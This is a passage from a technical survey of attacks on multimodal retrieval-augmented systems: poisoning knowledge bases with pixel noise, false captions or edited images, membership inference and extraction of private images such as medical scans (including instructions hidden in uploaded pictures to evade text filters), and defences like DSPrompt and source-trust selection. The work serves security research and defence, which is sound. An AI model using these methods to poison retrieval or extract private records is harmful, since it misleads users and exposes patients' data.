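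With full access to the models, the attacker starts from an irrelevant page and changes each pixel value by at most 8/255. To meet both the retrieval and the generation condition, the attacker minimises a weighted sum of two losses, one for each. If $Q^+$ is the set of targeted questions, $Q^-$ the rest, and $S$ the retriever's similarity score, the retrieval loss for the planted page $I'$ is

$$\mathcal{L}_R=\sum_{q\in Q^-}S(q,I')-\sum_{q\in Q^+}S(q,I')$$

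Minimising the retrieval loss moves the page closer to the targeted questions and away from the others, so that it isn't retrieved for those other questions. Minimising the generation loss makes the model more likely to give the attacker's answer to targeted questions and the correct answer to the rest. In the universal version, $Q^+$ contains every question, and the target answer is always the same useless reply.

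#### Targeted and universal attacks

Shereen and colleagues tested CLIP and two newer retrievers, ColPali and GME, which are much better at finding document pages. In the 2025 preprint, a malicious page aimed at one question ranked first with all three retrievers, and the generators repeated the attacker's answer almost word for word. The 2026 journal version repeats each attack from five different starting pages. There, the malicious page ranked first with ColPali only 60% of the time, so the choice of starting page evidently matters.

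The preprint also tested one page against five related questions, all with the same intended reply. SmolVLM, a small open model, generated the replies in this test. The reply score is the average similarity between the actual and intended replies, where 1 means identical, not the share of questions that drew the intended reply.

| Retriever | Planted page came first (%) | Similarity to the intended reply |
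|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 100 | 1.00 |
| ColPali | 100 | 0.10 |
| GME | 60 | 1.00 |

With ColPali, the page reached the generator every time but did not mislead it. The optimisation seems to have ensured retrieval by sacrificing the page's ability to mislead the generator.

The universal attack worked only against CLIP. Shereen and colleagues show two altered pages as examples. One ranked first for every test question in its collection and the other for 82%, but the test sets had only about 20 questions in one and 10 in the other. The attack failed against ColPali and GME partly because they place text and images closer together than CLIP does, which makes a hub (an item close to many queries) less effective.

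ColPali also scores pages differently. It gives every question token $q_i$ and every page patch $p_j$ its own embedding, and adds up the best match for each token:

$$S(q,I)=\sum_i\max_j\;q_i\cdot p_j$$

Under ColPali's scoring rule, a planted page would need a patch that closely matches each word of each question to rank first for every question. The preprint's tests of other ways to combine the scores suggested that this rule accounts for part of ColPali's resistance.

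#### Without access to the models

In the preprint's tests, pages altered for one set of models didn't work on another. An attacker can overcome this limit by optimising a page against several candidate models at once. For a single targeted question, this worked almost perfectly when the victim's models were among the candidates, except that including ColPali made the page less effective against GME.

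An attacker can also print the falsehood on the page, which requires no access to model weights. Shereen and colleagues had commercial models generate pages designed to match a question and state the wrong answer. In their preprint, such a page ranked first for its one target question with all three retrievers, and the replies had a similarity of 0.79 to 1.00 to the intended answer. Against a system that answers from screenshots, a plausible page containing a false sentence is therefore almost as effective as optimised noise, and far easier to make. This method is closer to the text attack in PoisonedRAG than to the other picture attacks.

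Printed pages did much worse when they targeted several questions. With the group of five, they ranked first for only 20% to 40% of the questions, and the replies bore no resemblance to the intended one. No method without access to the models achieved a universal attack. All the generators in the study had fewer than four billion parameters, so the exact figures may not apply to the large models in commercial products.

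### Which placement works in which system

The table sets each placement against the four ways to build the store. "Visible facts" are those that an edited picture can show.

| Design | False caption | Pixel noise | Edited detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image-text pairs with fused embeddings | Works if outsiders can write captions | Works with the retriever's weights | Untested, though the picture should still rank well |
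| Machine-written captions | Fails, since the operator writes the text | Should fail if the caption stays accurate | Works for visible facts |
| Questions and images in one shared space | No effect on the ranking, but can mislead if passed on | Works with the retriever's weights | Works for visible facts |
| Page screenshots | No separate caption to change | Works with the models' weights | A printed falsehood works for a single question |

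Pixel noise should fail against a caption index because the search never uses the image's embedding. FAIRP's pictures keep their accurate captions, and a caption about traffic cones won't match a question about a church. An attacker could instead use noise to make the captioning model write a false caption, but the attacks tested here don't do that.

The false caption in the shared-space row could be the easiest attack when the attacker can edit an existing entry. The genuine picture already ranks well for the relevant questions, so the attacker does not need to optimise anything. Changing 1847 to 1874 in its caption would be enough, provided the system passes captions to the generator.

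An operator can close that route by having a model write every caption. For questions like the tourist's, this would remove the attacker's 1874 from the collection, but also the correct date, which a photograph doesn't normally show.

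## What the knowledge base can reveal about its contents

An attacker who can't add or change entries can still learn what a private knowledge base contains by asking questions and studying the answers. The harm depends on what leaks, for example from a hospital's image archive.

In membership inference, an attacker who has a particular image tries to determine whether the knowledge base contains it. For example, an employer with a copy of an employee's chest scan could query a cancer clinic's assistant to test whether the scan is in its knowledge base. If it is, the employee is probably a patient there, and the employer has learned this without reading the medical record.

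In caption recovery, the attacker has an image and wants the text stored with it. Someone who finds an unlabelled scan might obtain the radiologist's notes this way, along with the patient's name if the entry includes it. This exposes far more about the patient than confirming that the scan is in the knowledge base.

Extraction means copying many entries, and the attacker doesn't need to have a scan already. It harms every patient whose entry is copied, as well as the hospital, which has a duty to protect the records and may have spent years building the collection.

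Membership tests also have a legitimate use, since photographers may want to know whether a company has copied their work into its index. Older tests look for traces of a picture in a model's weights. In multimodal retrieval-augmented generation, a picture can affect the answer only if the retriever returns it, so deleting its entry from the index ends the leak.

### Asking the system directly

In the simplest attack, which Al-Lawati and Wang (2026) tried in *Do Multimodal RAG Systems Leak Data?*, the attacker uploads a picture and asks in plain words whether it matches any retrieved picture, or which caption belongs to it. The attacker knows nothing about the system's internals and doesn't optimise anything.

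The experiments used four collections of roughly 600 to 2,500 entries each: web pictures, radiology images, drawings of Pokémon, and MRAG-Bench. Half of the test pictures were in the collection. CLIP retrieved twenty candidates, a reranker kept five, and one of three open VLMs with seven or eight billion parameters answered. The table shows averages across the three VLMs. F1 combines precision, the share of "yes" answers that were right, with recall, the share of stored pictures that the test found. A perfect score is 1.

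| Collection | Membership (F1) | Target entry reached the VLM, caption test (%) | Caption recovered word for word (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pictures (Conceptual Captions) | 0.97 | 89.2 | 68.4 |
| Radiology (ROCOv2) | 0.91 | 59.7 | 41.2 |
| Pokémon drawings | 0.96 | 75.3 | 72.1 |
| MRAG-Bench | 0.95 | 82.3 | 75.4 |

The membership scores depend on half of the test pictures being members. On MRAG-Bench, InternVL3.5 identified 99.5% of the stored pictures with a precision of 82.0%, so it also answered "yes" for about 22% of the pictures that weren't stored. If only one in a hundred of an attacker's pictures were in the collection, about 4% of its "yes" answers would be right. The result for Qwen2.5-VL on the radiology images is more worrying because it identified 80.6% of the stored scans with no false positives. A "yes" would therefore be useful evidence even to an attacker who had little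 prior reason to think a scan was stored.

### What the reranker hides

Al-Lawati and Wang used different rerankers for the two tests. In the membership test, the reranker compared the user's picture with the stored pictures. An exact copy of the user's picture is the best possible match, so it stayed in the final five at least 99.5% of the time.

For captions, the reranker compared the user's picture with the stored text. Let $x$ be the picture, $c_t$ the caption the attacker wants, and $\psi$ the reranker's score. The target survives the cut to $k$ entries only if fewer than $k$ other captions fit the picture better:

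$$\#\{j\neq t:\ \psi(x,c_j)>\psi(x,c_t)\}<k$$

A caption written for one abdominal scan may describe another patient's scan just as well, so the reranker can drop the right entry. For the radiology images, the target was always among the twenty candidates, but the reranker retained it only 59.7% of the time when selecting five and 79.5% when selecting ten. Random selection would have retained it 25% and 50% of the time. Removing the reranker raised Qwen2.5-VL's rate of word-for-word recovery from 45.1% to 78.3% on these images, but only from 83.5% to 91.7% on the web pictures, whose captions fit them more closely.

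Keeping more entries in the model's input doesn't always help the attacker. With all twenty radiology entries, Qwen2.5-VL recovered 70.2% of the captions, but InternVL3.5 recovered 33.8%, down from 41.0% with five entries, presumably because it mixed up the similar scans.

Reranking by caption is a poor way to protect privacy because a doctor who submits the same scan for a legitimate reason also loses the best-matching entry. When the right entry was missing, the VLM often repeated another retrieved scan's caption word for word, which in a hospital would be a different patient's notes.

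### Altered pictures and stronger models

A collection might store pictures in altered form, so Al-Lawati and Wang cropped, blurred, rotated or otherwise changed the stored copies while the attacker kept the originals. On the web pictures, the average F1 for membership ranged from 0.60, with rotation and flipping, to 0.96. On the radiology images, the same changes cut word-for-word caption recovery by up to 72%.

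Rotation works mostly by making images harder for the VLM to recognise, rather than harder to retrieve. In a test on the Pokémon drawings, CLIP and the reranker still retrieved the rotated copy 91.5% of the time, but Qwen2.5-VL recognised only 45.2% of the stored drawings, compared with 83.2% for InternVL3.5. Protection that relies on a model comparing images poorly will probably weaken as models improve. On the unaltered radiology images, for example, the three-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL had an F1 of 0.004 because it almost never answered "yes", while the seven-billion-parameter version scored 0.89 and the newer Qwen3-VL-8B scored 0.94.

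An attacker can also alter the query image to match changes made to the stored pictures. *MrM* simulated a collection of flipped, greyscale, cropped or blurred pictures, and its membership test remained effective when the attacker submitted several versions of each picture.

### Tests that never mention membership

*MrM*'s main method is to cover an object in the picture and ask the system what is missing. If the collection contains the original, the retriever will probably return it, and the VLM can see the object there. The attacker chooses objects that are hard for another VLM to guess and counts how many attempts the system needs. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the system needs $1/p$ attempts on average, so a stored picture should need fewer because retrieving it raises $p$.

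The researchers connected eight commercial models, including GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2 and Claude 3.5, to collections of everyday photographs and instructed them not to reveal membership. This instruction made direct questions much less effective, with an AUC between 0.52 and 0.72. (AUC is the probability that a stored picture scores higher than one that isn't stored, so guessing gives 0.5.) The covered-object test reached 0.74 to 0.85. With false alarms on 5% of absent pictures, the test found 59% to 75% of the stored pictures from Flickr and 21% to 57% of those from COCO.

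Combining the results for ten pictures brought the AUC close to 1 in most cases. This would help a photographer who suspects that a company has copied a whole portfolio. It would equally help someone who has ten scans of the same patient.

*Riddle Me This! Stealthy Membership Inference for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) applies a similar idea to text. Its attack uses natural-sounding questions about a document, and the paper reports low detection rates.

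Some systems accept only text questions, so the attacker can't upload the picture. In *ImageAuditor*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied this case from a copyright holder's viewpoint. Their method writes a query that should retrieve the picture if the knowledge base contains it, then checks how closely the output resembles the picture. A plain caption often isn't specific enough to retrieve it. In systems that generate pictures, plain captions retrieved the target 33% to 53% of the time, compared with 90% to 96% for optimised queries.

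With four queries per picture, the AUC was 0.87 to 0.91 for the picture-generating systems and 0.85 for a VLM answering questions from a collection of 58,075 images. These figures assume the auditor knows which embedding model the system uses. When the auditor used a weaker substitute, the AUC for the picture-generating systems fell to around 0.75. An artist could reasonably use such a score to decide whom to ask for an explanation, but it would be weak evidence in a lawsuit.

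### Copying out many entries

In *Beyond Text*, the earliest of these extraction studies, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) sent each system 500 text queries made from random fragments of web text. The queries retrieved only 101 distinct images from a radiology collection of 79,789. But Gemini 2.0 Flash, which can output images, made near-identical copies of 81 of those 101, by one pixel-based measure.

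A system restricted to text output can still reveal the writing in its images. In a collection of 1,539 handwritten pages, the queries retrieved 75, and Gemini transcribed at least 80% of the words on each of those.

Jica, Verberne and colleagues (2026) extended this to 2,500 queries in *Walking the Embedding Space*. They attacked systems that answer with a picture, such as an assistant that returns a comparable scan. The attacker can't see the retriever, the generator or the collection, but knows the subject area and has some similar public pictures. The text box may have a filter, so the attacker puts the instruction in the uploaded picture. The attacker bases each new query on what earlier ones returned, to steer the search towards entries it hasn't reached.

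The table gives the range across two generators, Lumina and Gemini 2.5 Flash Image. The loose test checks for matching local features and wrongly flags 5% to 13% of unrelated pairs. The strict test requires more than 80% of pixels to have nearly the same colour and wrongly flags at most 3% of unrelated pairs.

| Collection | Entries | Reached | Share reached | Copied, loose test | Copied, strict test |
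|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiology | 79,793 | 909–999 | 1.1–1.3% | 593–611 | 103–264 |
| Document scans | 10,537 | 923–1,043 | 8.8–9.9% | 208–566 | 141–318 |
| Web pictures | 14,154 | 631–748 | 4.5–5.3% | 257–416 | 23–98 |

The system retrieved one entry per query, so 2,500 queries could reach at most 3.1% of the radiology collection. Within that limit, the main obstacle was that queries kept retrieving the same entries. The first 500 queries reached 273 to 356 new entries, but the last 500 reached only 50 to 131. A separate run of up to 5,000 queries reached 1,401 radiology images, less than 2% of the collection. The adaptive search still reached 1.8 to 5.6 times as many entries as a search that did not use earlier results.

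Even with low coverage, an attack that extracted a hundred good copies of patients' scans would be a serious breach for a hospital. However, the experiments favour the attacker in some ways, because Jica and colleagues built the systems themselves and added no defences. An instruction in the picture extracted almost as many distinct images as one in the text (585 against 607), but the team didn't test whether a detector would catch either.

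The studies differ most in what the attacker has at the start.

| Study | Attacker starts with | Queries | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Al-Lawati and Wang | The picture | One per question | Text |
| *MrM* | The picture | Several per picture | Text |
| *ImageAuditor* | The picture and usually the embedding model | Four per picture | Text or a picture |
| *Beyond Text* | Random web text | 500 in total | Text or a picture |
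| Jica and colleagues | The subject area and similar public pictures | 2,500 in total | A picture |

### When the correct answer is the leak

The covered-object test works because the system is designed to retrieve relevant entries and use them in its answers. It is therefore unclear whether a useful system can avoid revealing whether a given item is in its knowledge base.

Take a question whose answer the attacker already knows. Let $\rho$ be the probability that the retriever returns the relevant entry if it is in the collection, $a_1$ the accuracy with that entry and $a_0$ the accuracy without it. *ImageAuditor* splits its membership score into retrieved and non-retrieved cases, and the same split works here. Storing the entry raises accuracy on this question from $a_0$ to $\rho a_1+(1-\rho)a_0$, a gain of

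$$\rho\,(a_1-a_0)$$

Now suppose the attacker guesses "stored" whenever the answer is correct. This test finds stored entries at a rate of $\rho a_1+(1-\rho)a_0$ and gives false alarms at a rate of $a_0$. The attacker's advantage for this test is the difference between the two rates, again $\rho(a_1-a_0)$, which is exactly the accuracy that the entry adds.

If a doctor asks what one patient's scan showed in 2019, and only one entry in the knowledge base contains the answer, a reliably correct answer reveals that the entry exists. The hospital can't hide the scan's presence in the knowledge base from anyone who gets that answer, so it can only decide who is allowed to ask.

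A question about what scans like this one usually turn out to show exposes less. If forty entries support the same answer, removing any one of them changes almost nothing, so $a_1-a_0$ is close to zero and the answer reveals little about any individual patient. A correct date for the tourist's parish church may well reveal that the collection has an entry on the church, but that harms nobody.

Much of the leakage in these experiments is unnecessary. Few doctors need a stored caption repeated word for word, so a system could refuse to do it without becoming much less useful.

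### Reducing the leaks

Al-Lawati and Wang instructed their VLMs to refuse the attacker's requests, but all of them still complied. They then had other models screen the question first. GPT-5.2 and Llama Guard 4 flagged the caption request, but none of the five models they tried reliably flagged the membership question, which reads like an ordinary request to compare pictures. Al-Lawati and Wang didn't measure how often the screening would block legitimate questions.

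Query limits can slow extraction, but they do little against membership tests that need one to four queries. Limits are less effective against extraction because later queries find fewer new entries, although Jica and colleagues argue that this makes limits attractive. Stopping their attack after 500 queries would have cut the number of queries by 80% but the number of entries reached by only 56% to 66%. An attacker could also get round a per-account limit by using several accounts.

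Withholding raw entries is a more promising defense against extraction. A system can compare its output with the retrieved entries and block anything too similar, whatever the attacker's instructions were. Jica and colleagues suggest this filter but didn't test it, and they point out that it would also block a comparable scan that a doctor had asked for. Nor would it stop a one-word answer from revealing whether an item is in the knowledge base.

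Adding noise to the system's answers can give a mathematical guarantee, called differential privacy. It requires that, for any two collections $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one entry, every possible answer $y$ satisfies

$$P(y\mid D)\le e^{\varepsilon}\,P(y\mid D')$$

A smaller $\varepsilon$ means more privacy. With $\varepsilon=1$, a single-query membership test with a 5% false-alarm rate can find at most 13.6% of stored entries. The same limit applies to useful answers, so if the system answers a question correctly 5% of the time without an entry, adding the entry can raise that to at most 13.6%. The guarantee also weakens with repeated queries. Four such queries together have an $\varepsilon$ of up to 4, which guarantees almost nothing at that false-alarm rate.

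This drawback has been calculated rather than measured. *ImageAuditor* does not test differential privacy or noisy outputs. *Privacy-Aware Decoding* (2025), which tries to reduce leakage while the model writes its answer, covers language models rather than VLMs.

Access control per entry avoids this trade-off for users who shouldn't see an entry at all. If the system searches only what the user is allowed to read, other entries can't affect the answer, so no question can reveal them. The check has to come before the search, because a system that picks the top five entries and then removes the forbidden ones might return only three, which reveals that two hidden entries matched.

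Such control doesn't help when the assistant's purpose is to show doctors similar cases from other patients. In that case, the hospital can remove names and other identifying details before indexing the entries. An attacker who recovered a caption would then get a description of a disease without the patient's name, but someone who already has a named scan could still find out whether it is in the archive.

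## Which defences work, and against which attacks

Every defence against knowledge poisoning depends on some sign that separates poisoned entries from legitimate ones, such as noise in the pixels or a caption that doesn't fit its picture, and it misses poisoned entries that lack that sign. For example, one poisoned entry pairs a copy of the tourist's photograph with a passage that describes the right church but gives the date as 1874 instead of 1847. The photograph is unaltered and the passage fits it, so an operator could catch the entry only by comparing the date with other sources or by finding out who supplied the entry.

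*Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) sorts seven defences by how they work. Some change the prompts or the retrieval procedure, some find and remove poisoned entries, and some do both. The sign of poisoning that a defence relies on is a better guide than this grouping to which attacks it will miss. A defence can also discard unpoisoned evidence, and several studies don't measure how often this happens.

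### Rewording, deduplication and cleaning

*Poisoned-MRAG* tested four simple defences against its own attack, which planted five image-text pairs per question. The retriever returned three entries, and the attack counted as a success if the VLM gave the attacker's answer.

#### Paraphrasing the question

Both kinds of planted entry in this attack begin with a copy of the user's question, which makes them more similar to the query. Paraphrasing the question weakens that similarity. GPT-4 rewrote each question in five ways and left the user's picture unchanged. The clean-label attack's success rate fell from 94% to 74% on InfoSeek, but only from 88% to 87% on OVEN. The dirty-label attack's rate fell by three points on InfoSeek and one on OVEN, because its entry also contains a copy of the user's picture, which still matches when the question is reworded.

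The dirty-label attack would still usually succeed even if this defence worked perfectly. With the copied question removed entirely from the planted text, the attack succeeded 76% of the time on both collections.

Edemacu and Shokri tested paraphrasing users' questions as a defence against MM-MEPA, their attack that puts a false caption on a genuine picture. On WebQA with CLIP, the retriever returned the planted caption for 89.1% of the original questions and 89.3% of the paraphrased ones. On MultimodalQA with CLIP and BLIP-2, paraphrasing lowered accuracy under attack from 31.3% to 27.4%. Edemacu and Shokri don't report accuracy on paraphrased questions without an attack, so the defence's effect on ordinary use is unknown.

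#### Removing duplicate pictures

*Poisoned-MRAG* tests a defence that deletes entries with duplicate pictures, which it finds by comparing hashes, short fingerprints that are the same for identical files. The defence did not affect the clean-label attack, since all its pictures differ. In the dirty-label attack, the five planted entries for a question share one picture, so only one entry survived. On InfoSeek, this attack's retrieval success fell from 1.00 to 0.33, and the share of questions that got the attacker's answer fell from 98% to 54%.

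The 0.33 probably means that the one surviving planted entry was always among the top three results, not that the retriever missed it two times out of three. The researchers describe retrieval success as the proportion of planted pairs among the top results, so one planted entry in three gives exactly a third, and the figure on OVEN is also 0.33. This reading is an inference from the numbers, but the attack's 54% success rate supports it, because a VLM would rarely give the attacker's answer without seeing the planted entry.

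If so, the test also shows what a VLM does when the attacker wrote only one of the three entries it receives. The VLM gave that entry's false answer to 54% of the questions on InfoSeek and 78% on OVEN. The original experiment couldn't show this, because all three entries were planted.

An attacker can easily evade the removal of exact duplicates. Changing one pixel in each copy gives every file a new fingerprint but barely changes its embedding. Matching near-duplicates would be harder to evade, but it could delete legitimate photographs taken from the same spot. Even exact matching can delete legitimate entries in an encyclopedia where several passages share one picture.

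#### Searching with only half the query

The researchers also varied how the system searches, using 20 questions from InfoSeek. They searched with the picture alone, with the question alone, and with each separately before merging the two lists of results. With only 20 questions, each one accounts for five percentage points in the table.

| Search | Accuracy, no attack | Clean-label success | Dirty-label success |
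|---|---|---|---|
| Picture and question fused | 95 | 95 | 100 |
| Picture only | 35 | 60 | 85 |
| Question only | 15 | 75 | 40 |
| Separate searches, merged | 60 | 65 | 85 |

None of these defences offers a good trade-off between accuracy and protection. The merged search reduces accuracy the least, but accuracy still falls by 35 points when there is no attack, and the dirty-label attack succeeds 85% of the time.

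Searching by question alone weakens the dirty-label attack more than the clean-label attack, which is odd because both use the same kind of text. The stored pictures probably still affect this search. The clean-label noise moves a picture towards the whole query, including the question, while the dirty-label attack's copied photograph resembles only the user's picture.

#### Purifying the images

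Purification is meant to remove the attacker's noise from every stored image. The method in this test applies a linear transformation to remove the noise, then restores the content with a diffusion model, a kind of image generator. On OVEN, it lowered the clean-label attack's success rate from 88% to about 22%. It lowered the dirty-label attack's success rate by only four points, because that attack uses unaltered photographs, which have no noise to remove. It also lowered accuracy without an attack from 82% to 70%.

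The researchers think the method requires too much computation for large systems, since it took about 23 hours on four A100 graphics processors. But that is roughly one second of processor time for each of the 335,135 images, and each image needs processing only once. The 12-point loss of accuracy seems a more serious drawback.

The result may also overstate how well purification works. The attack could change each pixel value by up to 32/255, four times the usual limit, and the attacker did nothing to prepare for purification. An attacker who knew about the defence could look for changes that survive it.

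### Mismatched captions and edited pictures

An operator can compare each caption with its picture and reject pairs with low similarity. Edemacu and Shokri measured this similarity for genuine and planted captions on MultimodalQA. Every retriever they tried gave heavily overlapping scores for the two groups. They don't report a detection rate, but the overlap limits how well any threshold could separate them. If the two distributions were identical, a filter that rejected 5% of genuine captions would also catch only 5% of planted ones.

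This is to be expected, because the similarity between the embeddings of a caption and a picture depends mostly on their subject, which a false caption can share with a true one. A caption that gives a church's completion date as 1874 instead of 1847 still describes the same church. Comparing the caption with the picture region by region might detect a false claim about a singer's earrings, but it couldn't detect a false completion date, because the photograph doesn't show the date.

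Vis-Poison, an attack by Liang and colleagues, introduces a falsehood by editing a detail in a picture. They tested TruFor, a forgery detector from 2023, on 180 edited pictures, and it blocked seven (3.89%). The average detection score was 0.11, far below the threshold of 0.5. This may be because forgery detectors often rely on differences between a retouched area and the rest of the photograph, whereas a modern editing model may regenerate the whole picture.

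Another defence checked captions of the edited pictures. GPT-5.4 wrote the captions, a safety filter searched them for hidden instructions, and another model checked their claims against the web. This blocked 41 of the 180 edited pictures (22.78%). The captions usually omit the edited detail, so the fact-checking model often has no false claim to find.

Liang and colleagues don't report how often either check blocks genuine pictures. If the text check also rejected a fifth of genuine entries, its 22.78% detection rate would be almost worthless.

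The same text check did much better against attacks that state the falsehood in text. It blocked every sampled entry from PoisonedEye, which relies on an explicit instruction, and many from PoisonedRAG and MM-PoisonRAG. But web fact-checking should work best for claims that many websites cover, and a VLM can often answer those without retrieval. The checker may find no source for more obscure facts, such as the date of a small parish church.

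An operator could instead run the check after the question arrives. The captioning model would then describe the detail that matters, and the fact-checker could examine it. That would add work to every query, and Liang and colleagues didn't test it.

### Training the retriever to resist noise

Liu and colleagues designed DSPrompt (published August 2026) to make the retriever less sensitive to pixel noise, so that altered entries drop out of the results before reaching the VLM.

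One defence keeps the weights of a CLIP-type retriever fixed and inserts a few trainable vectors, called soft prompts, into every layer. Each layer processes them along with the ordinary image patches or words, then discards them. The number per layer rises from one near the input to four in the deepest layers, where most of the processing that relates images to text takes place. The soft prompts increase the retriever's parameter count by less than 1%.

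#### The min-max training

Training pits the soft prompts against a simulated attacker. At every step, the attacker picks the hostile text that the current retriever ranks highest. It then adjusts the pixels of an unrelated picture, by up to 5% of the brightness range, to raise the score further. The soft prompts change to push that entry down, and the attacker starts again against the improved retriever:

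$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{L}(\theta;\,q,d^+,\tilde d)\big],\qquad \tilde d=\operatorname*{arg\,max}_{|\delta_j|\le\epsilon,\;T}\ s_\theta\big(q,(I_0+\delta,\,T)\big)$$

Here $\theta$ is the soft prompts, $q$ is a query, $d^+$ is the genuine entry that answers it and $s_\theta$ is the retriever's similarity score. The poisoned entry $\tilde d$ consists of the unrelated picture $I_0$, the noise $\delta$ and the hostile text $T$. Generating new poisoned entries at every step keeps the soft prompts from overfitting to a fixed set.

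The loss has three terms:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{q\to d}+0.5\,\mathcal{L}_{d\to q}+\mathcal{L}_{\text{anc}}$$

The main term rewards the retriever for ranking the genuine entry above a set $\mathcal{N}$ of wrong ones, which contains the new poisoned entries and the genuine entries for other queries:

$$\mathcal{L}_{q\to d}=-\log\frac{e^{s_\theta(q,d^+)/\tau}}{e^{s_\theta(q,d^+)/\tau}+\sum_{d\in\mathcal{N}}e^{s_\theta(q,d)/\tau}}$$

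The constant $\tau$ is 0.07, so small differences in similarity have a large effect. In one example from Liu and colleagues, genuine entries had a similarity of about 0.80 to the query and poisoned ones about 0.97. With one entry of each kind, the fraction is 0.08 and the loss is 2.5. If training lowers the poisoned entry's similarity to 0.60, the fraction rises to 0.95 and the loss falls to 0.06.

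The term $\mathcal{L}_{d\to q}$ reverses the roles of query and entry. It rewards each genuine entry for being closer to its own query than to other queries, which discourages hubs. The anchor term $\mathcal{L}_{\text{anc}}$ is the squared distance between the new and original embeddings of genuine queries and entries. It limits unnecessary changes to the results of harmless searches.

Training uses the original retriever's top-ranked entry as $d^+$, so the training collection must be free of poisoned entries. If an attacker had already planted one, the soft prompts could learn to keep it ranked first.

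#### Results

Liu and colleagues trained on 5,000 queries and tested on separate ones. In the table, success is the percentage of queries for which the system gives the attacker's answer. Fidelity is the percentage of answers that match those the undefended system gives with a clean collection. Both DSPrompt columns refer to the system under attack.

| Attack and data | Success, no defence | Success, DSPrompt | Fidelity, no defence | Fidelity, DSPrompt |
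|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedEye for a class, Places365 | 81.15 | 6.66 | 17.70 | 93.18 |
| PoisonedEye for a class, ImageNet | 62.67 | 4.40 | 39.84 | 95.40 |
| MM-PoisonRAG, global, WebQA | 87.00 | 0.64 | 14.74 | 80.21 |
| Poisoned-MRAG, clean-label, InfoSeek | 60.00 | 12.00 | 30.00 | 70.00 |

These reductions are large, even though the simulated attacker in training resembled only PoisonedEye. Ha and colleagues had found that both of their MM-PoisonRAG attacks got past existing defences. DSPrompt nearly eliminates the global one.

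The InfoSeek result is the least certain. The test had 50 target questions, so 12% is six questions, and the true rate could plausibly lie between 6% and 24%. A poisoned entry still ranked first for 18% of these questions, although Liu and colleagues write that this figure fell to single digits on all four datasets. The improvement came entirely from poisoned entries ranking first less often. When one did rank first, it misled the VLM about as often as before, in six of nine cases compared with thirty of fifty.

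The fidelity results suggest some harm to honest users. On InfoSeek, 30% of answers differed from the clean system's, but only 12% were the attacker's. The other changes may have occurred because the new retriever returned different evidence. On WebQA, the entries it returned were only 69.5% as relevant as the original results, as measured by the original retriever. Liu and colleagues compare answers with the clean system's answers rather than with correct ones, so the effect on accuracy is unclear.

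The average query took 6.67 seconds instead of 3.60, or 1.85 times as long. This slowdown is surprising for a method that adds at most a few vectors per layer, and a better implementation might reduce it.

The comparison method, RoCLIP, was designed to train CLIP on untrusted data. Liu and colleagues adapted it to replace each retrieved picture's text with the most similar text in the collection, which should separate a planted picture from its false passage. It lowered PoisonedEye's success rate on Places365 to 26%, but the clean-label attack still succeeded 58% of the time, and running with RoCLIP took 3.08 times as long as running without a defence.

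#### Copied pictures and edited details

All the attacks in the table use optimised pixels, but a dirty-label entry uses an exact copy of the user's picture. The two pictures have the same embedding whatever the soft prompts are, so training can't separate them. DSPrompt could still lower the score of the entry's text, since its simulated attacker uses texts that repeat the question or demand a particular answer. But the entry's text can be a genuine encyclopedia passage with one digit changed, which does neither and so contains nothing for the soft prompts to suppress.

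Editing a detail of a genuine picture, as in Vis-Poison, poses a similar problem. The edited picture has nearly the same embedding as the original. The anchor term is meant to keep genuine embeddings in place, so it will probably keep the edited picture's embedding in place too. Liu and colleagues did not test copied pictures or edits of this kind.

The DSPrompt evaluation also didn't report a final test in which the attacker knew about the defence. It reused each attack as designed in the original study. For PoisonedEye, this included a version built to defeat RoCLIP by making the planted picture and text more alike, but no attack in the final test targeted the trained soft prompts.

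Pixel noise often stops working when the retriever changes for any reason. FAIRP's altered pictures, for example, rarely worked on a second retriever. DSPrompt may therefore have succeeded partly because its encoder differs from the one the attacker optimised against. In training, though, the simulated attacker targets the current soft prompts, so DSPrompt could plausibly resist a prepared attacker too. The obvious test would be to freeze the finished retriever, give an attacker its weights and let the attack run for as long as necessary.

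### Checking entries against other evidence

Returning more entries can expose a false date that looks right on its own, because other sources may give a different one. In *Poisoned-MRAG*, with five planted pairs per question, the clean-label attack became much less successful once the system returned more than five entries. The researchers think the VLM could detect that the genuine pictures matched the user's and the altered ones didn't. The dirty-label attack, whose entries have a matching picture, kept a success rate above 80%. When the attacker planted ten pairs, returning more entries made little difference to either attack.

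Against Vis-Poison, returning three pictures instead of one lowered the share of false answers by only about seven percentage points on average, from 3.3 for Qwen3.5 to 11.1 for Llama 4 Maverick. The extra pictures in that test were probably unrelated to the subject of the edited one. A genuine photograph of the same subject might help more, because it could contradict the edited picture.

IRAG, which Ruikun Luo and colleagues presented at the 2026 ACM Web Conference, compares pictures with text and adds what they call hazard separation. Liang and colleagues describe this as isolating the retrieved image-text entries to limit the influence of poisoned text. That should help when one false passage would otherwise affect how the model reads the rest. According to Liu and colleagues, though, it depends on having several redundant references for each query. A parish church, unlike a cathedral,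 may have only one. Neither Liang's group nor Liu's tested IRAG, so they give no figures for how well it works against edited details or copied pictures.

#### Choosing which source to trust

*Trust Before Fusion* (Eletter, Aijaz and Nakov, July 2026) instead describes a system that writes three answers to each question: one from parametric knowledge, one from the retrieved text, and one from the retrieved text and image together. A language model then rates the evidence and chooses among the answers. In the Field-Selector version, the system falls back on parametric knowledge whenever the model rates the text as conflicting, suspicious or weak. A simpler version, TextTrust, rates the text without seeing the image details or the three answers.

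The test had 110 factual questions, each with clean or corrupted text and with a clean image or one of seven kinds of corrupted image. GPT-4o-mini wrote the answers, made the choices and graded the results against trusted evidence. The table converts the scores to a scale of 0 to 100.

| Method | Clean text | Corrupted text |
|---|---|---|
| Parametric knowledge only | 76.8 | 76.5 |
| Retrieved text only | 92.0 | 43.0 |
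| Retrieved text and image | 90.8 | 49.0 |
| Most typical of the three answers | 90.8 | 48.1 |
| TextTrust | 83.6 | 76.5 |
| Field-Selector | 88.1 | 75.1 |

Choosing the most typical of the three answers fails because two of them rely on the same corrupted text. Those two agree with each other, so the method rejects the correct answer, which comes from the model's parametric knowledge.

Field-Selector does much better, mainly because it falls back on the parametric answer when the retrieved text is corrupted, as it did in 98.9% of such cases. This works well here because GPT-4o-mini could already answer most of the questions, scoring 76.8 without evidence. For a question about an obscure church, the fallback would avoid the attacker's date but probably produce another wrong one.

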